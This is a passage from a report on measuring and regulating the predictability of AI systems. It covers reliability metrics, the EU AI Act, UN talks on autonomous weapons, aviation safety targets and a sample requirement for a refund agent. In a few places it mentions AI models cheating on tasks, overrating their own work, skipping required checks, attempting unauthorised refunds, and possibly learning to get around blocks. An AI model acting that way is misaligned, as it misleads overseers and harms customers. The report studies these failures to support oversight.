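The difference would matter to anyone using the horizon as a forecast. If the model's success rate falls with task length as GPT-5's did, an 11-hour horizon implies about a 43% chance of success on a 16-hour task, while a 270-hour horizon implies about 91%. The 270-hour estimate is also far beyond the range that METR considers reliable. A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, but a researcher who wants to know what the model could do without cheating has a harder problem, because a run that ends in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have finished the task properly.

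In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that engineers can't yet apply this definition directly to AI agents, because an agent may get the right result in an unsafe way, and no one knows the full range of requests it will face or the conditions it will work in. The paper offers its metrics as a first step, to be refined while the formal definitions develop. Pan and colleagues are more confident about the older methods, provided the engineer states the failures, the operating conditions and the evidence together.

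Their example of self-driving cars shows why failure counts need a measure of how much the system was used. Companies that tested cars on California's public roads had to report disengagements, occasions when a car left autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues analyse 479 of them, from four companies between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by total disengagements than by disengagements per mile, because some drove much further than others. Few reports of failures by AI agents include an equivalent of mileage, such as hours of work or the number of tool calls.

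The choice of statistical model also mattered. Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to fall by about 2% a month. The usual formula for independent events gave a standard error about half the size of that trend, which suggested a weak improvement. But the events varied more than the formula assumes, and once the researchers allowed for this, they could not distinguish the trend from zero.

### The main studies side by side

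The table lists the main studies of AI predictability by the choices their researchers made. "Before" and "after" mean before and after the task unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Outcome | Predictor | Timing | Main score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Success, mostly on software tasks | A curve based on task length | Before | Task length at a given success rate | 50% or 80% success |
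| AnimalAI study in Zhou and colleagues | Success at navigation tasks | A trained model | Before | Brier score | None |
| GPT-3 study in Zhou and colleagues | Correctly tidied data | An assessor, or the model itself | Before for the assessor; the model had to run first | Brier score | Reject if the chance of success is below 1% |
| Pacchiardi and colleagues | Correct answers to benchmark questions | Assessors that read the question | Before | AUROC, Winkler's score, predictably valid region | 20%, 10% or 5% errors |
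| *General scales* | Correct answers on 20 benchmarks | An assessor that uses demand ratings | Before | AUROC, ECE | None |
| *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* | Success on web research and airline tasks | The agent itself | After | ECE, AUROC, Brier score | None |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Correct code | A reviewer built on the same model | Before, during and after | ECE, AUROC | None |
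| Carlini | Correct answers by GPT-4 | People | Before | Log loss | None |
| Vafa and colleagues | Correct answers by eight models | A program trained on people's expectations | Before | Agreement between expectations and results | Optional heavy penalty for unexpected failures |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Whether a program meets its requirements | People | After | Confidence out of 5 | None |
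| Mayne and colleagues | A model's answer to an altered question | Other language models | Before | Share of errors removed | None |
| Blandfort and Pawar | Rates of conduct | The model itself, or other models | Before the tests | Correlation | None |
| Jones and colleagues | Highest chance of unwanted behaviour | Extrapolation from a small test | Before larger-scale use | Size of the error | Within a factor of ten |
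| Williams and colleagues | Rates of misbehaviour | A simulated deployment | Before release | Direction and size of the change | Changes by a factor of at least 1.5 |

No two studies made all the same choices. Only Pacchiardi and colleagues start from an error rate that a user might accept, though Vafa and colleagues' heavy penalty has a similar purpose.

Four of the studies report an AUROC, but the figures aren't directly comparable. The general-scales study mixed easy benchmarks with very hard ones, which makes a high AUROC easier to reach, while Kaddour and colleagues used only difficult programming problems. This difference in difficulty alone could explain much of the gap between 0.84 and 0.58 in the invoice firm example.

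### Comparisons that still hold

The safest comparison is between predictors that forecast the same runs of the same system. They then face the same randomness in the outcomes, so a lower average Brier score means a better forecaster, apart from sampling error. In the GPT-3 study, the models' own confidence beat the assessor at every size. But Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a study by Schellaert and colleagues in which an assessor outperformed the models' own confidence across more than 100 BIG-bench tasks. Both comparisons are fair, which suggests that neither method is always better.

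A less accurate forecaster can be more useful if its forecast comes earlier. GPT-3 had to run before it could give its own confidence, while the assessor could reject a task before GPT-3 ran. By rejecting every task to which it gave less than a 1% chance of success, the assessor avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. GPT-3's success rate was 69.2% on the remaining tasks, compared with 55.2% on all tasks. A firm that pays for every request might prefer the assessor despite its worse Brier score.

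Researchers can also compare different systems that attempted the same tasks, as long as they ask for confidence in the same way and use a score that adjusts for differences in accuracy. AUROC and the reduction in Brier score relative to each system's own success rate both make this adjustment. The predictably valid region does not, because it is designed to reward accuracy as well as foresight.

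*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* meets most of these conditions, because the researchers gave all 15 models the same tasks and asked them the same questions about their confidence. Its ranking still applies only to those models with the software that ran them. The researchers used one such program for each benchmark and acknowledge that others could give quite different results. It also matters which version of the paper a figure comes from, because an earlier preprint had a mistake in the repeatability calculation.

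It is easier to defend the claim that several studies found the same bias than the claim that the bias was larger in one of them. Agents overrated their work on airline tasks, reviewers overrated code written by the same model, and people were confident in programs with hidden defects. The methods differ so much that a flaw in any one of them couldn't explain all three results. Together, the results are good evidence that overconfidence is common, but they don't show whether people or models are more overconfident.

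Researchers could solve some of the remaining problems by publishing every forecast with its outcome. Anyone with the 100 records for systems A and B could calculate every score in the table, try a 7% tolerance or relabel B's confidence. Pacchiardi and colleagues already publish results for each question, so other researchers can test new assessors on the same answers. But if researchers asked an agent for its confidence only after it had finished, no later analysis will show whether it could have warned the user before it started.

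## What laws and treaty texts require

Researchers each choose their own outcome, predictor and score, but a legislator could make those choices for everyone. Such a law would have to specify what must be foreseeable, who must be able to foresee it, how they must show that they can, and how good their predictions must be. The main texts on civilian and military AI partly specify the first two. For the last, they mostly use words such as "appropriate" and "adequate".

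### Four articles of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes heavy requirements on high-risk systems, which include programs that rank job applicants or assess whether someone can repay a loan. Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15 are the most relevant to predictability, though none of them uses the word.

Take a company that sells banks a program for assessing loan applicants. The Act calls the company the provider and the bank the deployer. A loan officer at the bank oversees the program's recommendations.

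Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The provider therefore has to estimate how often the program might, for example, turn down creditworthy applicants because of their ethnic background. To do this, it has to forecast the program's conduct over many cases, but it doesn't have to identify which applicants will be harmed.

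The same article comes closest to setting a level. The provider must test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider chooses the thresholds, but must do so before testing, so it can't pick them to fit the results. If one company requires its lending program to be right about 85% of applicants and another requires 95%, both programs can pass. An inspector could object that 85% is too low, but Article 9 contains no figure to support the objection.

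Article 13 requires the provider to give the bank instructions that state the accuracy it can expect, how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe performance for particular groups of people. Under such a rule, the maker of the daylight robot could not report only the 70% success rate if it knew that the robot fails after dark. Likewise, a provider that knows its program does badly with self-employed applicants has to say so, and the bank can then send those applications to a person. The article doesn't prescribe a method for finding such patterns, so a provider that searches less thoroughly may have less to disclose.

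Article 14 concerns the loan officer rather than the bank. The provider has to design the system so that she can understand its limits, notice "unexpected performance", avoid relying on it too much and override it "in any particular situation". She can override it sensibly only if she can tell, before or after seeing the recommendation, which cases are likely to be wrong, so the article comes close to requiring case-by-case foresight. However, the provider has to enable her to do these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't require anyone to test whether she can spot bad recommendations. The lack of a required test is a serious omission because people are poor at foreseeing the failures of AI systems.

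Article 14 contains one precise rule. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces on a street camera, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can make exceptions for policing and border control. The rule sets the number of reviewers but doesn't limit how many errors may get past them, which depends partly on whether they make the same mistakes. If each reviewer missed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 4%, but the second reviewer would add little if the same resemblances fooled them both.

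Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must declare the accuracy and its metrics in the instructions. This is closer to average accuracy combined with repeatability than to the other candidate definitions. But "consistent" could mean that the same applicant gets the same result twice, or that the program makes as few errors in December as it did in June, and a program could do one without the other.

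### The missing technical standards

Some of this vagueness is deliberate. EU product law usually sets a general duty and leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the duties it covers.

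In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards on topics including risk management, human oversight and accuracy. In the request, "accuracy" means a system's ability to perform its task, and statistical accuracy is only one way to measure this. CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they adopted a faster procedure, aiming to have the main standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

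The delay was one reason for postponing the duties themselves. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Under it, systems such as the loan program must comply with the four articles from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The standards could make providers' claims much easier to compare, for instance by prescribing how to measure accuracy and report the results for each group. They are less likely to set a single accuracy level, because the same articles cover lending, exam marking and border control. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards don't arrive or are inadequate, but it would have the same difficulty setting one level for such different uses.

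### Forecasts in the code of practice

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how developers can meet those rules. The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models and is more explicit about forecasting than the four articles are.

A developer that signs the code must define risk tiers for its models and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. It must also estimate the probability and severity of large-scale harm, though this estimate may be qualitative.

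These forecasts concern a company's future models and harm to society. A loan officer would learn nothing from them about the next applicant. The code lets each developer decide what risk is acceptable, subject to a safety margin, and sets no maximum forecasting error. The EU's AI Office would also need many such forecasts, and their outcomes, to judge whether a company forecasts well.

### Foresight in the law of armed conflict

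The problem is harder for commanders using lethal autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and attack a target without human intervention. The operator may not know precisely which target the system will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, already requires some foresight. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the civilian harm they expect against the military advantage they anticipate, and refrain from attacks whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. For example, a commander who sends an autonomous drone to search ten square kilometres for tanks needs to know what the drone might mistake for a tank and who is likely to be nearby, though she doesn't need to know which tank it will hit.

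Since 2024, a group of government experts has worked on rules for lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would bar the use of these weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law). Under the draft, states should also ensure that the people responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control the effects, for example by restricting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

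Such restrictions reduce how much a commander has to foresee. If a drone wrongly identifies one in 50 of the objects it attacks, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful strike is 6% with a limit of three attacks and 87% with a limit of 100. The commander can predict much more about what will happen under the lower limit, even though the drone is equally accurate in both cases.

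The December draft doesn't define "anticipated" or say what would be adequate. Nor does it use the word "predictable".

### The argument over one adverb

Predictability had returned by the draft of 7 July 2026, one of two draft reports listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. The Red Cross described that draft in ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The draft kept the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. A further clause called for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate, and the functions that identify, select and engage targets had to be "adequately predictable and reliable". The Red Cross reads the two provisions together as putting the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice.

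In August the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, suggested removing "adequate" because delegations had complained about ambiguous terms. He also wanted the clause to cover the weapons' effects as well as their operation. The delegates argued about this on 2 September, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software.

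Türkiye objected that without the adverb the clause could amount to a guarantee that nobody can give "for any complex system, human operated or otherwise". It asked for "adequately", "sufficiently" or "to the extent feasible". According to the United Nations transcript, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom also asked for a qualifier that afternoon. Türkiye's objection was sound, because without a qualifier the clause could be read as requiring either perfect predictability, which no weapon can achieve, or some unspecified degree of it, which is as vague as the wording with the adverb.

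Australia came closest to defining how predictable a system should be. Under its standard, a system should be predictable enough to inform human judgment and to ensure that its functioning and effects comply with the law. This identifies what should be predicted and who should predict it, and it ties the required level of predictability to a decision that a person has to make. It does not specify how often that person's predictions may be wrong.

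Other delegations disputed the terms themselves. Russia said it did not understand what they meant or how states would apply them, and offered to work on definitions. The United Arab Emirates said predictability, traceability and explainability had no agreed technical or legal definition. The United Kingdom made a similar point about their legal meaning, though it noted that engineers use all three terms widely. The UK took "traceable" to mean that someone can reconstruct the data and logic behind an AI system's output, not trace a weapon back to an accountable commander.

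Pakistan gave the clearest defence of the clause by explaining the purpose of each term. The draft required people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether its use would be lawful. They can make that judgment only if they can anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability), and they can rely on it only if the weapon behaves that way consistently (reliability). Investigators need traceability and explainability to find out afterwards who was responsible. Ukraine thought it was common sense to require predictability and reliability, since any responsible user would want both.

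Pakistan explains persuasively why the words belong in the text, and Russia is right that they need definitions. A commander needs to anticipate what a weapon will do, but two states that accept this could still test the same drone differently and reach opposite conclusions.

The United States raised a more basic objection, saying that humanitarian law contains no abstract duty to understand a weapon. It also said that the ban on effects nobody can anticipate and limit was unclear and repeated other rules. It proposed instead that states should, "as appropriate", ensure that people can understand the weapons' capabilities and anticipated effects, by testing the weapons for reliability. The American version dropped the word "predictable" but kept much of the idea, since testing reliability under expected conditions provides evidence for predicting how a weapon will perform.

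### What the experts adopted

The chair circulated a revised draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not think the disputed words were agreed legal terms or had a shared interpretation. He said he had added wording to explain what they meant and required in this context. That afternoon, according to the United Nations record, Chile regretted that explainability was no longer on a par with "predictable, reliable and traceable", which implies that those three requirements were still in the draft.

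The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) puts the number of countries at 128. A week later, at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair summarised the result without mentioning predictability. He said the risk-reduction measures rest on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

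At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced many last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. The July and September drafts are therefore unreliable sources for the exact wording that states adopted. They are better evidence of what states disagreed about, which still included the meaning of the terms a day before adoption.

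Türkiye also limited what it was agreeing to. Hours before the adoption, it said in a statement recorded by the United Nations that the text created no new legal obligations and that the references to control and human judgment set no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law. If other states take the same view, even an explicit predictability clause would add little to what each already believes the law requires.

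### Two more years of talks

The treaty's members considered the report at their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International.

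The conference, which ended in the early hours of 21 November, gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, A News reports. Members settled on the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants a treaty that prohibits unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. Its August paper explains how restrictions on targets can make a weapon's effects easier to foresee. A tank is a military target by its nature and will still be one when the weapon reaches it, but a civilian bus that has carried soldiers may have gone back to carrying civilians. The Red Cross would therefore allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military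 targets by nature, so that a commander has fewer changes to anticipate.

Russia considers existing law sufficient. It told the September meeting that humanitarian law applies fully to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. Russia is partly right. Existing law already bars a commander from using a weapon if she has no idea what it will hit, because she can't make the judgments the law requires. But it doesn't specify how much testing she needs before she can claim to know. A treaty that requires "adequately predictable" weapons wouldn't specify this either, so states can vote for binding rules without agreeing on a standard.

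### The American directive

The January 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must show through realistic tests that a weapon functions as anticipated, even against enemies who adapt to it. The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

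One provision covers cases in which prediction fails. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input before continuing. Like a limit on the number of attacks, this lets a commander bound the outcome without predicting every step.

The US Defense Department's directive requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, so someone has to judge whether the test results are good enough. That is more than the UN drafts require. But the directive gives the officials no failure rate to apply, and the department can waive their review when there is an urgent military need. The department can also rewrite the directive, because it is an internal policy. American officials have defended the directive's call for "appropriate" human judgment as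 deliberately flexible, arguing that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and mission.

The table sets out how each text answers the four questions.

| Text | What must be foreseeable | To whom | How they show it | What level suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 9 | Risks of harm | Provider | Tests against thresholds set beforehand | Risk that the provider judges acceptable |
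| AI Act, Article 13 | Accuracy, and what could change it | Deployer | Instructions for use | "Sufficiently transparent" operation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The system's limits and when to override it | The person overseeing it | Design and information, with no test of the person | "Appropriate and proportionate" |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Accuracy and consistency | Provider and deployer | Declared metrics | "Appropriate" |
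| Code of practice | Riskier future models and large-scale harm | Developer | Estimates with reasons | The developer's own criteria |
| UN drafts, 2025–26 | Effects in attack, and later also operation | Those responsible for use | Testing and simulations | What humanitarian law requires; "adequately" in some versions |
| Directive 3000.09 | Functioning in realistic conditions | Commanders, operators and senior officials | Realistic tests and senior review | "Sufficiently robust" |

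### Whether the standard should stay open

There are good reasons not to write a number into a law or treaty, because how much an error rate matters depends on the use. A drone that misidentifies one object in 50 might be acceptable against warships far from any civilian vessel, but not on a road full of refugees. A single limit on the error rate would either permit the drone in both places or prohibit it in both.

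Technology also changes faster than treaties. The experts needed three years to agree on their text, and any one of 128 countries could have blocked it. If they had included a test suited to the weapons of 2024, they might have spent the next three years trying to replace it. Exact limits also encourage companies to meet the limit without serving its purpose, as a developer could with a limit on calibration error.

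Lawyers are also used to open-ended terms. Courts have applied "reasonable care" for generations without a numerical threshold, and later defendants can learn a little more from each decision about what the phrase requires.

The argument against an open duty is that inspectors can't fully audit it without knowing what would breach it. Suppose an inspector finds that the loan program wrongly rejects 4% of creditworthy applicants. She can usefully check whether the provider set a threshold, ran the tests and told the bank the result, but she can't say whether 4% is acceptable. If she fines the provider, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover under the Act, it can reasonably ask where the law set the limit. If she doesn't, companies that set themselves strict thresholds will have paid for tests that their competitors avoided.

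Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, argue that clear definitions help regulators enforce rules consistently and show developers what their responsibilities are. For both "model" and "system", they propose a general definition of the concept and a second definition that applies it to current technology. Regulators could update the second as the technology changes without changing the first. Although the paper is not about predictability, the same approach would suit it.

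Aviation law already works in a similar way. The European rule for large aircraft requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", which is no more exact than "adequately predictable". The accompanying guidance sets the target of one per billion flight hours, which gives engineers a number to design to. The regulator can revise this guidance without a new law. A law can therefore state a duty in general terms and still be paired with an exact standard, provided that somebody has the job of writing the standard.

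The EU has asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards, with the Commission as a backup, so its four articles may be open-ended only temporarily. But they may stay that way, because an AI program's error rate can change with the next update or the next group of applicants, whereas the aviation figure rests on decades of accident records and on parts whose failure rates engineers can measure. If the standards fall short, an applicant who was wrongly refused a loan can still complain or go to court, and the law can develop through those cases.

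Weapons have fewer such safeguards. People harmed when a weapon misidentifies a target rarely reach a court, test results are usually secret, and neither the December draft nor the directive assigns an outside body to define "adequate". Leaving the word undefined does more damage in a weapons treaty than in the AI Act, because a state that declares its own weapon adequately predictable may never have to defend the claim.

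## What a standard for oversight would have to specify

People who oversee AI systems make several kinds of decisions, and each kind depends on a different forecast. A regulator that has to turn "adequately predictable" into a requirement an inspector can check therefore can't begin by choosing a numerical threshold.

### Matching the measure to the decision

| Decision | What the overseer needs to know | Suitable evidence |
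|---|---|---|
| Whether to approve a class of use | How often the system will fail across all such work | Failure rate on representative tasks, with repeated runs |
| When the system should stop and ask | How likely the current answer is to be wrong | Calibration and discrimination of its confidence |
| Which tasks to send to a person | Which tasks the system will get wrong | Failure rate among the tasks an assessor accepts, and the share it accepts |
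| Whether to let the system act alone | How often it will do something harmful or forbidden | Conduct forecasts, monitoring and limits on what it can do |

A hospital deciding whether to approve or ban a program for drafting discharge letters can use an average, because its decision covers all the letters. A doctor who has time to closely read only one letter in five needs a forecast for each letter to choose which ones to read.

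Most uses involve more than one of these decisions, so a standard has to combine measures. Pan and colleagues hold that the overseer needs both calibration and discrimination when a system's confidence determines whether it acts or asks a person. Routing requires a forecast for each task to select the safe ones. It then requires the average failure rate among the selected tasks, because only that rate shows whether the selection worked.

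A standard should limit unsafe conduct separately from other aspects of reliability, with a separate limit for each class of severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* keeps safety out of its overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. But its separate safety score can also hide the difference between rare severe violations and more frequent minor ones. To calculate it, the share of tasks with a violation is multiplied by the average severity of those violations, and the result is subtracted from 1. A minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent with severe violations on 1% of its tasks therefore scores 0.99 (1 − 0.01 × 1), the same as an agent with minor violations on 4% (1 − 0.04 × 0.25).

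### Deriving a limit from the cost of failure

For the decision to skip human review, the limit can come from the consequences. The earlier example of a $1 check and a $10 error is one case of a general rule. If a review costs c and always catches a failure that would otherwise cost L, skipping it saves c but loses p × L on average, where p is the chance of failure. Skipping therefore pays only when

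p < c / L.

The table applies this to a $5 review. The third column lists how many test cases the system would have to complete without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below the limit.

| Cost of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean test cases needed | Cost of the test at $5 a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1% | 300 | $1,500 |
| $5,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | $15,000 |
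| $50,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | $150,000 |

The test takes about 3L/c cases, so if grading a case costs as much as reviewing one, the test costs about 3L, or three times the loss it guards against. Whether it is worth the money depends on how many cases the system will handle. If the true failure rate is half the limit, skipping review saves $2.50 a case after allowing for failures. The firm then recovers the cost of the test after 600 cases in the first row and 60,000 in the last.

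The rule can also be used to calculate the value of predicting errors case by case. The invoice firm's assessor separated 750 invoices with a 4% error rate from 250 with a 68% error rate. If an error costs $100 and a review costs $5, the limit is 5%. A firm that knew only the overall error rate of 20% would review every invoice, for $5,000. With the assessor, it would spend $1,250 reviewing the high-error group and lose $3,000 to 30 errors in the low-error group, for a total of $4,250. The saving is only $750 because the low-error group is just below the limit.

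### Where the rule breaks down

The calculation assumes that every failure costs the same. If 1% of cases contain a $20 mistake and 0.01% contain a $50,000 one, the expected loss per case is 20 cents from the first kind and $5 from the second. A $5 review is then worthwhile, even though 100 of every 101 failures are trivial. Setting L to $20, the loss from a typical failure, would put the expected loss at about 20 cents and wrongly rule out the review.

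Reviewers also miss failures. If they catch only a share r, the limit becomes c/(rL). In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study, people fixed about 39% of the hidden defects. With reviewers like that, the limit for a $500 loss would rise from 1% to about 2.5%. For someone who can only choose whether or not to review, worse reviewers do justify less review, because a review that misses most failures isn't worth much.

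It leaves out the option of not using the system. A system that fails 1% of the time, at $50,000 a failure, loses an average of $500 a case without review and about $308 with those reviewers, including the $5 cost of review. If the work is worth $20 a case, the firm should not use the system, with or without review.

The rule can fail when harm is irreversible, because it treats a one-in-10,000 chance of losing $50,000 as equal to a certain loss of $5. An insurer with thousands of independent cases can reason that way, but a family business might not survive the loss, and a patient can't offset a permanent injury with her other treatments. Failures can also happen together, as when a faulty update causes the same mistake on 10,000 refunds in one afternoon.

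The rule is least convincing when someone other than the firm bears the loss. An agent that wrongly refuses a $500 refund costs the customer $500 and leaves the firm $500 richer, so a firm that counted only its own losses would never review refusals. L has to include everyone's losses. Even then, to save itself $5, the firm would expose customers to a risk they may not have accepted. A regulator can reasonably set a stricter limit than c/L for such cases, or require human review regardless of the probability of error, as the EU AI Act does for remote identification.

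### Stricter requirements for more autonomy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* recommends that reliability requirements rise with a system's autonomy. A programmer can reject a coding assistant's suggestion before it does harm, whereas a customer-service chatbot's answer is usually final. An agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unfit to work alone.

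The recommendation is sound, but it relies on the person to catch the system's failures, a role the paper calls a "reliability backstop". If reviewers catch only 39% of failures, about 6% of that agent's tasks will still end in a failure that nobody notices. A standard should set the requirement for the system and its reviewers together, and firms should plant known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. Otherwise a company could qualify for the lenient requirement by employing a reviewer who approves everything without checking it.

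An organisation can also increase an agent's autonomy in steps. The researchers suggest that it could require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a sandboxed pilot into real use. A refund agent might first draft decisions for staff to approve, then issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, then up to $500. If a review costs $5, the highest acceptable failure rate would be 10% at the second step and 1% at the third. Decisions that staff check at one step can serve as test cases for the next if the small refunds resemble the large ones, but they may not, because fraudsters have more reason to try for $500 than for $50.

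### What aviation and industrial safety measure

The FAA, the American aviation regulator, sets out a graded scale of failure-rate targets in its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The strictest is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
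| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

British regulators derived the last figure from rough estimates when they certified Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave one per 10 million. They then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them. A regulator of AI could likewise start from a rough estimate of the rate of harm when people do the job.

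Engineers check the billion-hour figure by calculating the probability of failure from the failure rates of parts. Confirming it by flying would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years for one aircraft. In one of the FAA's examples, a hidden fault is present a thousandth of the time and a second failure occurs once per million flight hours, so the two coincide about once per billion hours. This calculation is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers also have to look for common causes such as a fire or a shared power supply. As a further safeguard, no single failure is allowed to be catastrophic, however improbable.

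AI systems rarely permit such multiplication. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model strongly tended to fail together.

The FAA applies these probabilities only to "statistically controllable" hazards and considers it infeasible to put numbers on crew errors. When a system is too complex for engineers to test every state, the agency accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for finding and correcting mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. Similarly, the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) tells developers of airborne software to satisfy every objective for the level assigned to that software. Engineers disagree about whether software can have a meaningful failure rate. According to Daniels and Tudor, the industrial standard IEC 61508-3 accepts statistical methods for software reliability, while the aviation standard DO-178C rejects them.

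The billion-hour target is therefore a weak precedent for assigning a failure rate to a language model, which is more like the software and the crew than a valve, but it is a better precedent for setting stricter limits on more severe failures.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, distinguishes between failures caused by worn parts and failures caused by mistakes. In an overview of the standard, IEC (2022) describes a study of 34 incidents involving control systems. The main cause was a bad specification in 44% of them and a change made after the system entered service in another 20%. Data on how quickly parts wear out would not have predicted these incidents.

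The standard sets numerical targets for safety functions, each of which has one protective job, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure reaches a set level. A function at the lowest of four levels reduces a risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and one at the highest by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. (*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* says that the highest level requires a failure probability below one in 100,000, which is stricter than the IEC's own range.) If an unprotected hazard would kill someone about once in 10 years, a function that reduces the risk by a factor of 80 would lower that to about once in 800 years.

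Engineers can test whether a part meets such targets because its job is narrow, similar parts have a long record, and its design stays the same between tests. When someone modifies an aircraft, the FAA expects at least an assessment of how the change affects the existing safety analysis. By contrast, an AI agent receives open-ended requests, its supplier may replace the model several times a year, and few operators record both how many tasks it did and how many went wrong.

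Developers can still copy the practice of putting a simple safety function around a complicated system. Pan and colleagues recommend that every action with outside effects pass an independent check that the agent can't disable or alter. If an agent attempts an unauthorised refund in one case out of 100, and a block in the payment software fails once in 1,000 attempts, an unauthorised refund will get through in about one case out of 100,000. This assumes the agent doesn't learn to get around the block. Engineers can test the block thousands of times in an afternoon.

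### A complete requirement for a refund agent

An imaginary online shop uses an agent to answer refund requests. A staff member can check a decision for $5, and the shop wants the agent to settle claims of up to $500 without approval. The table sets out one requirement that an inspector could apply. Another shop would need the same rows with different numbers.

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
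| Outcome | A request fails if the agent pays the wrong amount, refuses a refund that is due, skips the identity check or does anything else its instructions forbid |
| Predictor | A separate assessor, which the shop fixes before the test |
| Information | The request, the order record and the agent's proposed decision, before any money moves |
| Task population | A random sample of real requests for up to $500 from the past three months, with extra requests in the less common languages |
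| Score | The failure rate among accepted requests, reported with the share accepted |
| Threshold | At most 1% overall and 2% in each language |
| Confidence level | 95%, which allows up to 9 failures in 1,600 accepted requests overall and 1 in 240 in each language |
| Retesting | The full test after any change to the model, instructions, tools, refund policy or assessor, and 100 random checks a week in between |

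The definition of failure covers conduct as well as results. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model on τ-bench's airline tasks. The paper also describes an agent that correctly changes a booking but skips the identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is genuine, so no harm follows, but an impostor could use the same shortcut. Aircraft engineers also count unintended functions as failures, not just the loss of a function, according to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*.

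The 1% threshold is $5 divided by $500. It is cautious for small refunds and gives a wrongful refusal the same weight as a wrongful payment. The requirement sets no minimum for the share of requests the assessor accepts. An assessor that rejected everything would be safe but useless, so the shop already has a reason to avoid one.

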